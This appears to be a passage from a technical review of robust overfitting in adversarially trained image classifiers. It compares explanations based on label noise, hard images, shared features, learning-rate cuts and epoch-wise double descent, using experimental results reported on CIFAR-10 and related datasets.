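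Dong, Liu and Shang next replaced the adversarial perturbations with Gaussian noise, at sizes up to 80/255, chosen to bring test error to a comparable level. There was no overfitting, so damaging the images is not enough to cause it. They attribute the difference to the labels, arguing that random noise leaves the true label distribution unchanged. That is doubtful at 80/255, because heavy noise can also make an image ambiguous, and their definition of label noise includes ambiguity that the label ignores. The comparison fits better with the narrower claim that overfitting comes from perturbations that push images towards particular wrong classes.

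The bound also contains the factor 1 − q, so overfitting should weaken when the training images are less ambiguous. To test this, they trained ten robust networks and scored each CIFAR-10 training image by the average probability the networks assigned to its label without an attack. Adversarial training at 8/255 on the highest-scoring images produced less overfitting. However, the score measures how easy an image is for an adversarially trained network, which may differ from how certain its true label is. The result is also what we would expect under any explanation that attributes overfitting to hard images.

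When they adversarially trained models at different budgets, also on 5,000 images, overfitting weakened as ε fell. The appendix lists a single test attack of 8/255 for these experiments. If they used that attack for the whole sweep, a harder test can't explain why overfitting grew with ε. It could explain the growth in sweeps that change the training and test budgets together.

Correcting the labels gave the clearest result. Dong, Liu and Shang trained one robust network in the usual way, then trained a second on a weighted average of the first network's softened predictions and the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the weights were 80% and 20%. They chose the weights and the amount of softening using validation images. With a PreAct ResNet-18 trained for 160 epochs and tested with AutoAttack, the gap between best and final robust accuracy fell from 5.9 points to 0.3 on CIFAR-10, from 5.0 to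 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and from 1.8 to slightly below zero on Tiny-ImageNet. Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose from 47.4% to 49.1%, so a lower peak does not explain the smaller gap there.

### Confident labels on hard images

Dong, Xu and colleagues also attribute robust overfitting to the labels, but they focus on a subset of images. A standard "one-hot" label gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and the network's prediction for the worst perturbation of such an image should be uncertain. One-hot labels still train the network to be fully confident. The network fits the easier images first and later memorises the hard ones, which reduces its robustness on test images. With a larger budget, perturbations of more images can reach a boundary, so one-hot labels are unsuitable more often.

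This account requires the same images in a dataset to be hard from one training run to the next. To check this, Dong, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained two networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two rankings was 0.85. The coefficient is the share of image pairs that both networks put in the same order minus the share that they order differently, so the networks agreed on about 92% of pairs. Between a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18, the coefficient was 0.78, which means they agreed on 89% of pairs.

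That is strong evidence that some images are consistently hard. It does not show that their labels are unsuitable or that they cause overfitting, because difficult but correctly labelled images would produce the same agreement. It also does not show whether the number of hard images grows with ε, which would require repeating the ranking at several budgets.

They also tested two ways of softening the labels. Label smoothing, which moves the same small amount of probability from the labelled class to the others for every image, reduced the CIFAR-10 gap under 10-step PGD from 7.7 points to 4.8. Temporal ensembling reduced it to 1.0. This method keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, so predictions that have always been uncertain can stay uncertain. The larger reduction from adjusting labels image by image supports the explanation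 that some labels are much worse than others, although the two methods also differ in strength and in other ways.

### Removing training images by their loss

Yu and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and left out images whose loss under attack fell within chosen ranges. Overfitting disappeared when they removed images with a small loss but remained significant when they removed those with a large loss. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with an ℓ2 budget of 128/255.

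Yu and colleagues left out small-loss images from the beginning of training, but left out large-loss images only from around epoch 100, just before overfitting sets in, to keep the optimisation stable. They also found that most of the overfitting came from images whose loss became small after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, rather than from those whose loss was already small.

They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack is no longer strong enough to make these images challenging, and training on them does harm. This only partly explains the dependence on ε. In their measurements, nearly all training images have a small loss at small budgets, where there is no overfitting, while large budgets produce a broad mixture of small and large losses. A small loss must therefore be harmful only when the budget is large, and they give no clear mechanism for this difference.

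A "small" loss can also be fairly high. In a training method based on this finding, Yu and colleagues raise the loss of any CIFAR-10 image whose loss is below 1.5. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, against 10% for a random guess. The method therefore prevents the network from becoming confident about perturbed training images in general, including ones it has barely learned.

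One version of this method raises the loss by shifting the network's weights during training. It cut the gap under AutoAttack from 5.9 points to 0.4 and improved best robust accuracy from 48.0% to 50.7%. Another version, which multiplies the loss, nearly closed the gap under 20-step PGD, but its best accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 28.1%. A smaller gap is therefore weak support for an explanation unless the model also stays robust under a strong attack.

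Yu and colleagues note that their finding disagrees with that of Dong, Xu and colleagues, who attribute the overfitting to large-loss images. Both findings could hold, because a hard image with an unsuitable label has a large loss while the network is learning general patterns and a small loss once the network has memorised it. Such an image could be among those whose loss became small after epoch 100, which caused most of the overfitting in the removal experiment. If so, leaving images out as soon as their loss becomes small would stop the network from fully memorising them, whatever made them hard.

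This does not explain why removing large-loss images failed to reduce overfitting. If the removal permanently excluded the hard images from epoch 100, the network could no longer memorise them, and overfitting should have weakened. However, Yu and colleagues do not make clear whether an image removed for its large loss could return. Many hard images may also have had a moderate loss by then and stayed in the training set.

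Two other experiments removed hard images and did reduce overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang trained on top-ranked images. Dong, Xu and colleagues used co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each selects small-loss images for the other to learn from. Co-teaching reduced the gap to 0.8 points under 10-step PGD and to 1.1 under AutoAttack. Both experiments used other networks to identify hard images, and Dong, Liu and Shang excluded those images from the start. Either difference could explain why the results conflict with those of Yu and colleagues.

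*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) supports a version of the hard-image account. Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18s, using six methods with ten random seeds each. At their most robust checkpoints, all 60 networks misclassified the same 5,217 training images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. Lee and Chung argue that later overfitting comes from memorising these images. The networks have not learned the images by that checkpoint, but if the loss on them became small later in training, they would fall into the group that Yu and colleagues identified.

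Lee and Chung's results are also evidence against calling the labels wrong. With a 34-layer Wide ResNet of width factor 10, there were only 1,559 images that none of the 60 networks could learn, so a larger network can learn most of the images that a smaller one cannot, using the same labels. The number of these unlearned images does not determine the size of the gap either. In Yu and colleagues' runs at 8/255, the Wide ResNet had about the same gap under PGD as the PreAct ResNet-18, although it has less than a third as many such images.

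### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature that a network uses to recognise an image. Some belong to one class, such as a deer's antlers, and others are shared between classes, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels help to rule out the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Early in training, using both kinds of feature reduces the loss. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by relying less on wheels, because with one-hot labels the loss penalises any remaining score for the wrong class. According to Wei and colleagues, this reduces its robustness on test images.

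To measure the use of shared features, they take the last layer of the network, which computes the score of class i as a weighted sum of features. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives a list of contributions to the score. Averaging these lists over attacked test images of class i gives an attribution vector A_i. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the class attribution similarity, or CAS, adds up the positive values:

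$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0).$$

In an invented example, wheels, a low roof and a cargo bed contribute (2, 1, 0) to the score for automobiles and (2, 0, 1) to the score for trucks. The cosine between these two vectors is 4/5 = 0.8. If the contributions change to (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), the cosine falls to about 0.06. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum CAS is 90.

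For budgets of 2 to 8/255, Wei and colleagues compared the best checkpoint with the last one. They found no significant difference in the similarities at 2/255, and an increasing loss of similarity as the budget grew. Above 8/255 the loss becomes smaller again:

| Training budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS, best checkpoint | CAS, last checkpoint | Fall from best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 16.6 |
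| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 10.2 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

CAS falls most at 8/255, as does robust accuracy measured in points. CAS falls less at 12/255 and 16/255 mainly because its peak is lower, which fits their view that networks trained at these budgets have fewer shared features to lose.

Their theorem on ε concerns a simplified problem with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. When a feature is present, its value varies around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier gives weight w₁ to class-specific features and w₂ to shared ones, and its training objective includes a penalty (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). They prove that, for some threshold ε₀ < μ/2, training sets w₂ to zero when the budget exceeds ε₀, while w₁ stays positive for every budget up to μ/2.

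The threshold follows from a short calculation. An image has one class-specific feature and two shared features, and each shared feature helps to rule out a different rival class. The loss depends on the strongest rival, so only the weaker of the two shared features counts, and its average value is μ − σ/√π. The attack lowers the correct score and raises the rival's, which costs 2ε for each unit of weight. Minimising the loss plus the penalty gives

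$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi} - 2\varepsilon}{\lambda}\right),$$

so ε₀ = (μ − σ/√π)/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.36. The shared features receive 65% as much weight as the class-specific ones at ε = 0.1, 29% at ε = 0.3 and none at ε = 0.4. Wei and colleagues also prove that a higher w₂, up to w₁, makes the classifier more likely to be right under attack, so training discards something useful. With smoothed labels, the threshold is higher.

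This theorem describes only the end point of training. In the simplified problem, gradient descent from zero would raise both weights steadily and keep their ratio constant, so the classifier would never learn shared features and then lose them. The theorem gives a reason why large budgets would discourage shared features, but the simplified problem does not reproduce the peak and decline in robust accuracy that define robust overfitting.

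The measurements also don't establish which change causes the other. At 8/255, CAS was much lower at the end of training than at epoch 10, yet robust accuracy was 5.6 points higher. Using more shared features therefore does not by itself make a network more robust. CAS also fell to 2.1 in a network that went through catastrophic overfitting. It may fall whenever a network becomes easier to fool, since Wei and colleagues compute it on attacked images, where the features already reflect the attack's success. An experiment that kept CAS high directly, without softening the labels, would show whether the loss of shared features causes the decline in robust accuracy or only accompanies it.

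### Telling the explanations apart

All four accounts are compatible with a gap that grows up to 8/255 and with weaker overfitting on easy images. They are also compatible with the success of soft labels, so that result helps less in choosing between them than its size suggests. Soft labels correct the mismatch that Dong, Liu and Shang describe, lower the confidence that Dong, Xu and colleagues consider excessive, keep the training loss from becoming very small, and preserve shared features by leaving some probability on related classes. Wei and colleagues found no large fall in CAS between the best and last checkpoints when they trained with soft labels from another network.

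The overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images is harder to explain with the account of Yu and colleagues. That experiment has no continuing attack that could become too weak for the network, and ordinary training on unaltered images also reaches a small loss without such overfitting. Something about the perturbed images or their labels must therefore matter besides how easy they are to fit. The result of removing large-loss images counts against the account of Dong, Xu and colleagues, unless many hard images remained. Repeating the removal with a fixed list of hard images, chosen in advance by other networks and left out either from the start or from epoch 100, would show whether timing explains the conflict. A control run would need to leave out the same number of images at random, since a smaller training set can itself change the gap.

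Training with budgets above 8/255 could help show whether robust overfitting comes from unsuitable labels or from the loss of shared features. If unsuitable labels are the cause, the gap should keep growing with ε for as long as the network can memorise the training set, because more labels should become unsuitable. Dong, Xu and colleagues found that TRADES could fit even random labels at 16/255, but that no method they tried came close to perfect robust training accuracy at 32/255. A wide network trained with TRADES should therefore have a larger gap at 16/255 than at 8/255 if labels are the cause. The gap should be smaller at 16/255 if the cause is the loss of shared features, because the network would have fewer of them to lose.

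## Learning-rate schedules and the first few hundred epochs

In 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy usually starts to fall soon after the first large cut in the learning rate, which scales how far each training step moves the weights. Rice and colleagues make that cut at epoch 100 in their reference run. Experiments with other schedules suggest that the learning rate is responsible for the fall, although a low rate seems to matter more than the act of cutting it. Without those experiments, the timing could be a coincidence, because a network might start memorising its training images around epoch 100 on any schedule.

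### Five schedules on CIFAR-10

Rice and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s at 8/255 with five schedules:

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 |
| Multiple-step | 0.1, reduced by 0.01 every 50 epochs until it reaches 0.01 | 500 |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a steady fall to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 | 200 |
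| Cyclic | a steady rise from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs, then a steady fall to 0 | 200 |
| Cosine | a fall from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | 200 |

Robust overfitting appeared with all five learning-rate schedules. With the piecewise schedule, robust test error dropped suddenly at epoch 100 and then rose. The smoother schedules mostly produced the same pattern with more gradual changes, and their best checkpoints were worse than the best checkpoint of the piecewise run.

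The cyclic schedule was a partial exception, because its best checkpoint came near the end of training. Robust error improved and then stalled while the learning rate was rising, and did the same while the rate was falling. Such a run hardly overfits as measured by the gap between its best and final error. But when Rice and colleagues stretched the schedule to 300 epochs, both the lowest and the final error got worse, which can be seen only by comparing runs of different lengths.

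Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, repeated the cosine and linear experiments and found severe robust overfitting after epoch 130. By then, the cosine schedule has lowered the rate to about 0.027 and the linear schedule in the table has lowered it to 0.046. A gradual schedule therefore seems to postpone the decline until the rate has fallen to between a quarter and a half of its starting value.

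The same group found a case where gradual schedules improved the best checkpoint. They tested a running average of the network's weights, in which each update keeps 99.9% of the old average and adds 0.1% of the current weights. With sudden tenfold cuts at epochs 100 and 150, the averaged network reached 49.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint. Spreading each cut over 50 epochs raised this to 50.6% with a cosine shape and 50.7% with a linear one. The gain is small enough to be noise, but the results show no sign of the penalty that Rice and colleagues saw without averaging. Final accuracy was poor under every schedule, at 43.8% with sudden cuts and 44.1% and 44.6% with gradual ones.

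### Tuning the first cut

The piecewise schedule gave the best checkpoint, so Rice and colleagues tried to improve it by changing one setting at a time. They ended these runs at epoch 150, before the second learning-rate cut, because most of the robust overfitting occurs soon after the first.

| Setting | Values tried | Lowest robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1, cut to 0.01 at epoch 100 | 46.7% |
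| Epoch of the cut | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 47.4%, 47.3%, 46.9%, 47.3% |
| Starting rate | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 47.4%, 46.7%, 48.7%, 51.0% |
| Rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 46.0%, 46.1%, 47.8%, 49.3% |

The epoch at which the learning rate is cut makes little difference. Changing it moves the error by a few tenths of a point with no clear trend, which gives a rough estimate of the noise between single runs. The improvement from 46.7% to 46.0% is therefore only modest evidence for a lower final rate, although the error does decrease with each reduction in the final rate across all five values, including the default. The rise to 51.0% with a starting rate of 0.5 is too large to attribute to noise.

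Robust overfitting persisted in all of these runs. Even the best setting gained only 0.7 points, much less than a network of this kind loses by the end of training, so the choice of checkpoint matters more than the details of the schedule. A deeper cut in the learning rate doesn't always give a better best checkpoint. In the table, the fiftyfold cut from 0.5 to 0.01 gave the worst result.

### Runs that end before the decline

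A short schedule can finish before robust overfitting has time to develop. Rice and colleagues trained a network against single-step FGSM attacks for 50 epochs, on a cyclic learning-rate schedule that peaked at 0.2, and it showed no robust overfitting. Its final robust test error was 53.22%, close to the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of their 200-epoch FGSM run, which overfit later in training.

The short run works as a form of early stopping, with the stopping point fixed in advance. Rice and colleagues note that the number of epochs must be chosen carefully, because the final network underperforms if there are too few and robust overfitting returns if there are too many.

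They found a similar effect with TRADES, whose published schedule lasts 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts at epochs 75 and 90. A PreAct ResNet-18 showed no decline on this schedule but did on the usual 200-epoch schedule. A Wide ResNet declined on both, so neither a short schedule nor a small network was enough to prevent the decline by itself.

Rice and colleagues suggest that the short schedule stops training early and that the smaller network has less capacity to overfit. The short schedule leaves only 25 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, compared with 100 on the longer one. The public TRADES code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the cut. When Rice and colleagues reproduced the original experiment, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best of all 100 epochs. Published results from this code therefore come from near the best point in training.

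### Whether the decline needs a cut

In the most direct test, Wang, Li and colleagues held the learning rate at 0.1 while training a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Robust test accuracy levelled off without declining, even over 1,000 epochs. In other runs with the same network and attack, they cut the rate at different times, and in each run the decline began right after the cut. The number of epochs alone therefore can't explain when the decline starts.

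Robust accuracy on the training images also levelled off at the fixed learning rate of 0.1, so the network was hardly memorising its training set. This rate seems to avoid robust overfitting by limiting how closely the network can fit the perturbed images.

They also varied the size of the cut, from none at all to a factor of 20, and found that deeper cuts led to more severe overfitting. They give figures for the averaged networks, trained for 200 epochs:

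| Rate divided by | PGD accuracy, best → final | Gap | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 56.43% → 56.23% | 0.20 | 50.80% → 50.75% | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 56.21% → 55.95% | 0.26 | 50.81% → 50.58% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 55.98% → 50.87% | 5.11 | 50.38% → 46.95% | 3.43 |
| 10 | 55.05% → 47.60% | 7.45 | 49.89% → 43.83% | 6.06 |

Presumably the same factor applies at both epoch 100 and epoch 150, so dividing by 1.5 would leave the final rate at 0.044, and dividing by 10 would leave it at 0.001. The smaller cuts almost remove the gap without lowering the best robust accuracy. They lower accuracy on unaltered images, which was 81.3% at the end of training with a factor of 1.3 and 84.9% with a factor of 10.

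Longer training can help when overfitting is controlled. Wang, Li and colleagues combined a smaller learning-rate cut with a penalty that keeps the network's predictions close to those of its averaged version. They also used CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another. Extending this training from 200 to 500 epochs raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3%. With averaging and CutMix alone, the extra 300 epochs raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

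In the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, robust test error began to rise before any cut to the learning rate, at the starting rate of 0.01. With ℓ2 perturbations, it was rising after only nine epochs. They suggest that robust overfitting starts when the learning rate is below some threshold, and that 0.01 was already below it. Dong, Liu and Shang also found overfitting at a constant learning rate, but in ordinary training on a fixed set of perturbed CIFAR-10 images.

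A learning-rate threshold would explain why the decline starts immediately after a sudden cut but later on a gradual schedule. However, the SVHN run at 0.01 and the CIFAR-10 run at 0.1 differ in dataset as well as learning rate, and SVHN may simply overfit sooner. Training CIFAR-10 at 0.01 from the first epoch and SVHN at a constant 0.1 would separate the effects of dataset and learning rate. Any threshold is also unlikely to be sharp, because Rice and colleagues still saw overfitting after a cut to 0.05, whereas the averaged networks barely declined at similar rates.

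*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and the training length from 50 to 200 epochs, but it trained only a prompt for a vision-language model. There was always a gap in robust loss between the training classes and new ones. This result concerns transfer to new classes, so it doesn't show whether robustness on the training classes peaks and then falls.

### A low rate is not always enough

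The usual learning-rate cuts harm some networks much less than others. In experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues, a VGG-16 network lost 6.3 points of robust accuracy under PGD between its best and final checkpoints. MobileNetV2, a compact architecture, lost 0.9 points under PGD and 0.7 under AutoAttack.

The training images also affect robust overfitting. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 in three runs that were identical until epoch 100. After that, one continued unchanged, a second left out images whose loss under attack was below 1.5, and a third kept those images but stopped perturbing them. The decline in robust test accuracy was greatly reduced only in the run that left the images out. Since the runs differed only in how they treated these images, the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

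Yu, Shi and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from the original images, not from the perturbations. They argue that the network learns features that withstand attack on the training images but not on the test images, and that these features come to dominate as the network fits the training set more closely. The third run is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because training on many unperturbed images is partly ordinary training, which could reduce robustness for a different reason.

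### Why a lower rate could cause overfitting

Wang, Li and colleagues describe adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who perturbs the images, and a trainer, who updates the weights. Their explanation relies on "non-robust features", patterns that help identify a class but that an attacker can change within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attack adds cat-like patterns to a training image of a dog, and the network labels it a cat. At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit many such images, so training and the attack stay in balance. At a lower rate, the network can form more intricate boundaries around individual images and learns to label the altered image a dog, so it associates some cat-like patterns with dogs. An attacker can then make the network mistake a test image of a cat for a dog by adding more cat-like patterns, which is easier than adding the patterns of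 another class.

To test the memorisation step, they attacked the training images at epoch 60 and kept the perturbed images that the network misclassified. Without a learning-rate cut, the network classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly at epoch 150 or later, but after a cut it classified most of them correctly.

They also looked at which classes the network confused. Their account predicts that a network that often mistook training dogs for cats before the learning-rate cut will more often mistake test cats for dogs after it. This correlation across pairs of classes grew steadily after the cut and stayed close to zero without one. It also appeared with cosine and linear schedules. The prediction is fairly specific, but it could also follow from Dong, Liu and Shang's label-noise account, which also involves memorising dogs that have come to resemble cats.

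In a further experiment, Wang, Li and colleagues added non-robust features to the training images, with changes of at most 4/255, then trained for ten more epochs from epoch 100. Stronger features lowered test robustness more, but the drop was much smaller when they left the learning rate at 0.1.

If an imbalance causes robust overfitting, a stronger attacker should restore the balance. One experiment raised the training budget after the first learning-rate cut but kept the test attack at 8/255. For the averaged networks, the gap under PGD fell from 7.5 points with the usual budget to 6.0 at 10/255, 4.0 at 12/255 and 0.8 at 16/255. Best AutoAttack accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.0% at 12/255, then dropped to 49.6% at 16/255. Final accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.9% with the usual budget to 73.1% at 16/255.

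This result is also evidence about the effect of the budget itself, because the gap shrank under a fixed test attack. The smaller gap counts against explanations based on unsuitable labels, unless the network could no longer memorise the images. In a separate sweep of budgets from 0 to 20/255, the same group found that overfitting peaked at around 10/255, which is consistent with the milder decline that Wei and colleagues saw at 16/255.

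Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, explain the role of the rate through the curvature of the training loss. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction in weight space is roughly λw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots and ends up farther from the minimum than it began. With momentum κ, which carries over part of the previous step, training is stable only if

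$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}.$$

For the usual κ = 0.9, the curvature limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions, and each cut in the rate lets it enter more of them. In Xu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 run, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while the variance of the gradient noise doubled.

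They use these measurements to estimate part of an upper bound on the robust test loss. The relevant term is λσ², where σ² measures how much the weights fluctuate along a direction. If γ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction, then for a network that has settled at a given rate,

$$\lambda\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,\gamma}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \frac{\eta\lambda}{1+\kappa}\right)}.$$

When η falls tenfold, this term falls by roughly the same factor, which could explain the sudden improvement after a cut. The term then rises as the noise and curvature grow, at the same time as the later decline. Averaging also suppresses weight fluctuations, so it may provide much of the benefit of a deep cut without letting training move into sharper regions. This could explain why shallow cuts worked well for averaged networks.

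However, curvature has a smaller direct effect in the formula than one might expect from the fourfold rise. Because λ appears only in the last bracket, it has little effect unless it is close to the stability limit. Well below that limit, doubling the noise would raise the term to only about a fifth of its value before the cut. This term alone could then explain why part of the initial gain is lost, but not why the error ends up higher than before the cut.

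Xu and Zhang also suggest why the same learning-rate cuts are harmless in ordinary training. Curvature there rises after the first cut but falls almost to zero after the second, while in adversarial training it stays high and keeps growing. They argue that a network can't reach a low loss on perturbed images without high curvature in at least a few directions.

Limiting curvature reduces overfitting. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, which favours flatter regions. In the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, it reduced the gap under PGD from 6.3 points to 0.6 for a PreAct ResNet-18. But Xu and Zhang observe that it also leaves the training loss high, so the improvement could come from weaker memorisation rather than lower curvature.

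## Training for thousands of epochs

Most runs in which robust test error rises are 200 epochs long, and the longest schedule Rice and colleagues tried is 500. In ordinary training, the test error of some networks rises in a similar way, then falls again if training continues long enough. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) report the same late recovery in robust test error in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of their paper on label noise. The recovery did not appear with the stepped learning-rate schedule that most researchers use, and at 8/255 it may not bring the error below its earlier minimum.

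### When ordinary training recovers

Nakkiran and colleagues explained epoch-wise double descent in 2019 with a quantity they called effective model complexity. It is the largest number of training images that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC}(\mathcal{T}) = \max\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(\mathcal{T}(S))] \le \tau \,\}.$$

Here S is a random training set of n images from the distribution D, 𝒯(S) is the network that the training procedure 𝒯 produces from S, Error_S is that network's error on S, and τ is a small tolerance. The procedure includes the number of epochs, so longer training raises the complexity.

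*Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates their hypothesis informally. Raising the complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the size of the training set, but can lower or raise it when the two are about equal. If a procedure could fit 5,000 images after 20 epochs, 50,000 after 200 and 500,000 after 1,000, then on a training set of 50,000 images any rise in test error should come around epoch 200 and be followed by a second descent. In adversarial training, the natural measure of complexity is the number of perturbed images the network can fit, so the risk of a rise would be greatest as the network approaches robust interpolation.

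Nakkiran and colleagues saw the second descent mostly when they added wrong labels to the training set. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much label noise the second descent requires. They trained ResNet-18s of four widths on CIFAR-10, gave up to 10% of the images random labels, and averaged each result over ten seeds.

With clean labels, test error fell steadily for networks of every width. When 2.5% of the labels were random, a small peak appeared, but it was no larger than the usual variation between epochs. With more label noise, the standard network and a wider one showed a clear double descent. Two narrower networks showed little or none at any noise level.

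Training through the second descent did not always beat early stopping. In the standard network, test error was lowest at the end of training when 2.5% to 5% of the labels were random. At 10%, the error fell a second time but stayed above its first minimum, so early stopping gave the better network.

Stephenson and Lee argue that this noise threshold conflicts with the hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues, which implies double descent at every noise level. As a counterexample, they trained a network normally for some number of epochs, then used an approximate formula to set the last layer's weights to the values they would eventually reach. Double descent disappeared at every noise level they tried, up to 40%, and with noisy labels the test error was lower than under standard training. Being able to fit more images than the training set contains is therefore not enough to produce double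 descent.

### Fast noisy features and slow clean ones

Their own explanation starts from a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. Such a model learns features that vary strongly across the training data quickly, and weaker features slowly. Stephenson and Lee assume that label noise affects only the strong features. Let x be the strength of a feature (an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix) and γ the learning rate. After t steps, the unlearned share of the feature is r = (1 − γx)^t, and its contribution to their formula for test error simplifies to

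$$r^2 + \frac{\sigma}{x}(1-r)^2,$$

where σ is the noise level. The first term is signal that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with training. The second is noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. Weak features have only the first term.

One strong feature and one weak feature are enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose each step learns 10% of what remains of the strong feature and 0.1% of what remains of the weak one. The total error starts at 2 and then develops as follows:

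| Noise in the strong feature, σ/x | First minimum | Later peak | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | none | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.88 | 3.00 |

With little noise, the slow gain from the weak feature outweighs the damage from fitting noise, so the error never rises. With moderate noise, the error rises briefly and then falls far below its first minimum. With heavy noise, the error falls again at the end, but the gain from the weak feature does not make up for the damage from fitting noise.

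An experiment by Stephenson and Lee supports this account. They trained a ResNet-18 on images reduced to their 100 largest principal components, which keep the coarse structure and 90% of the variance. The network could still fit the training set, but double descent disappeared and test error rose. The finer detail they removed was evidently useful and slow to learn.

Dong, Liu and Shang argue that copied labels act as noise in adversarial training. If so, the perturbation budget should act like the noise level. Robust test error should not rise with small budgets. With moderate budgets, it should rise and then fall back with longer training, and with large budgets it should fall back only partway.

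### Two readings of the rise in robust test error

Rice and colleagues found that increasing model width lowered robust test error, while training longer raised it at every width they tried. Double descent predicts that both should eventually lower test error, so they took these results as evidence that robust overfitting and double descent are separate phenomena.

Dong, Liu and Shang reply that the usual training run stops too early. They trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, using the standard 10-step PGD attack. Their runs lasted 1,000 epochs by default, at a constant learning rate of 0.1 and without weight decay. With width factor 5, robust test error fell, rose and then fell again. In a medium-sized network it fell and rose but did not fall again, and in a small one it fell throughout.

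Effective model complexity offers a simple explanation for these three curves. The small network never comes close to fitting the perturbed training set, the medium one gets close and stays in the range where overfitting is a risk, and the large one passes through that range. In ordinary training with noisy labels, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* also places the dividing line at the width where networks begin to interpolate. However, the medium network's curve may instead be a double descent that 1,000 epochs were too few to complete.

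Networks of a larger set of widths, trained on 5,000 images, support the idea that the transition is gradual, since the second descent becomes more complete as the network widens. Dong, Liu and Shang also found double descent in a PreAct ResNet-18 and in VGG-11, an older design without residual connections. All three architectures have between 9 and 11 million parameters, but the second descent came later in VGG-11, so the number of parameters alone does not determine when it starts.

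Their experiment with ordinary training on a fixed set of perturbed images also showed a second descent. This directly links the second descent in adversarial training to ordinary training, where wrong labels produce the same curve.

These results weaken the argument of Rice and colleagues, whose runs could have ended during the rise. They don't contradict what Rice and colleagues measured, because the learning-rate schedules differ. Dong, Liu and Shang also tried three changing schedules, each for 1,000 epochs:

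| Schedule | Learning rate | Second descent within 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 500 | no |
| Cyclic | rises from 0 to 0.2 over 400 epochs, then falls to 0 | yes |
| Cosine | falls from 0.1 to 0 | yes |

They suggest that the very low learning rate late in the piecewise run may only delay the second descent. This is plausible because each update then changes the weights very little. Even so, training with this schedule for five times the usual number of epochs would not reach the recovery. The description by Rice and colleagues still holds for the standard recipe.

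### Smaller budgets and clearer images

To see how the curve depends on the budget, Dong, Liu and Shang trained networks with width factor 5 on 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images for 1,000 epochs. Ordinary training, with a budget of zero, showed no double descent. The rise and the second descent appeared and became more severe as the budget increased. At about 4/255, the second minimum was as good as the first or better.

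Clearer images had a similar effect. On training sets of images that robust networks recognise relatively confidently, the second minimum matched the first.

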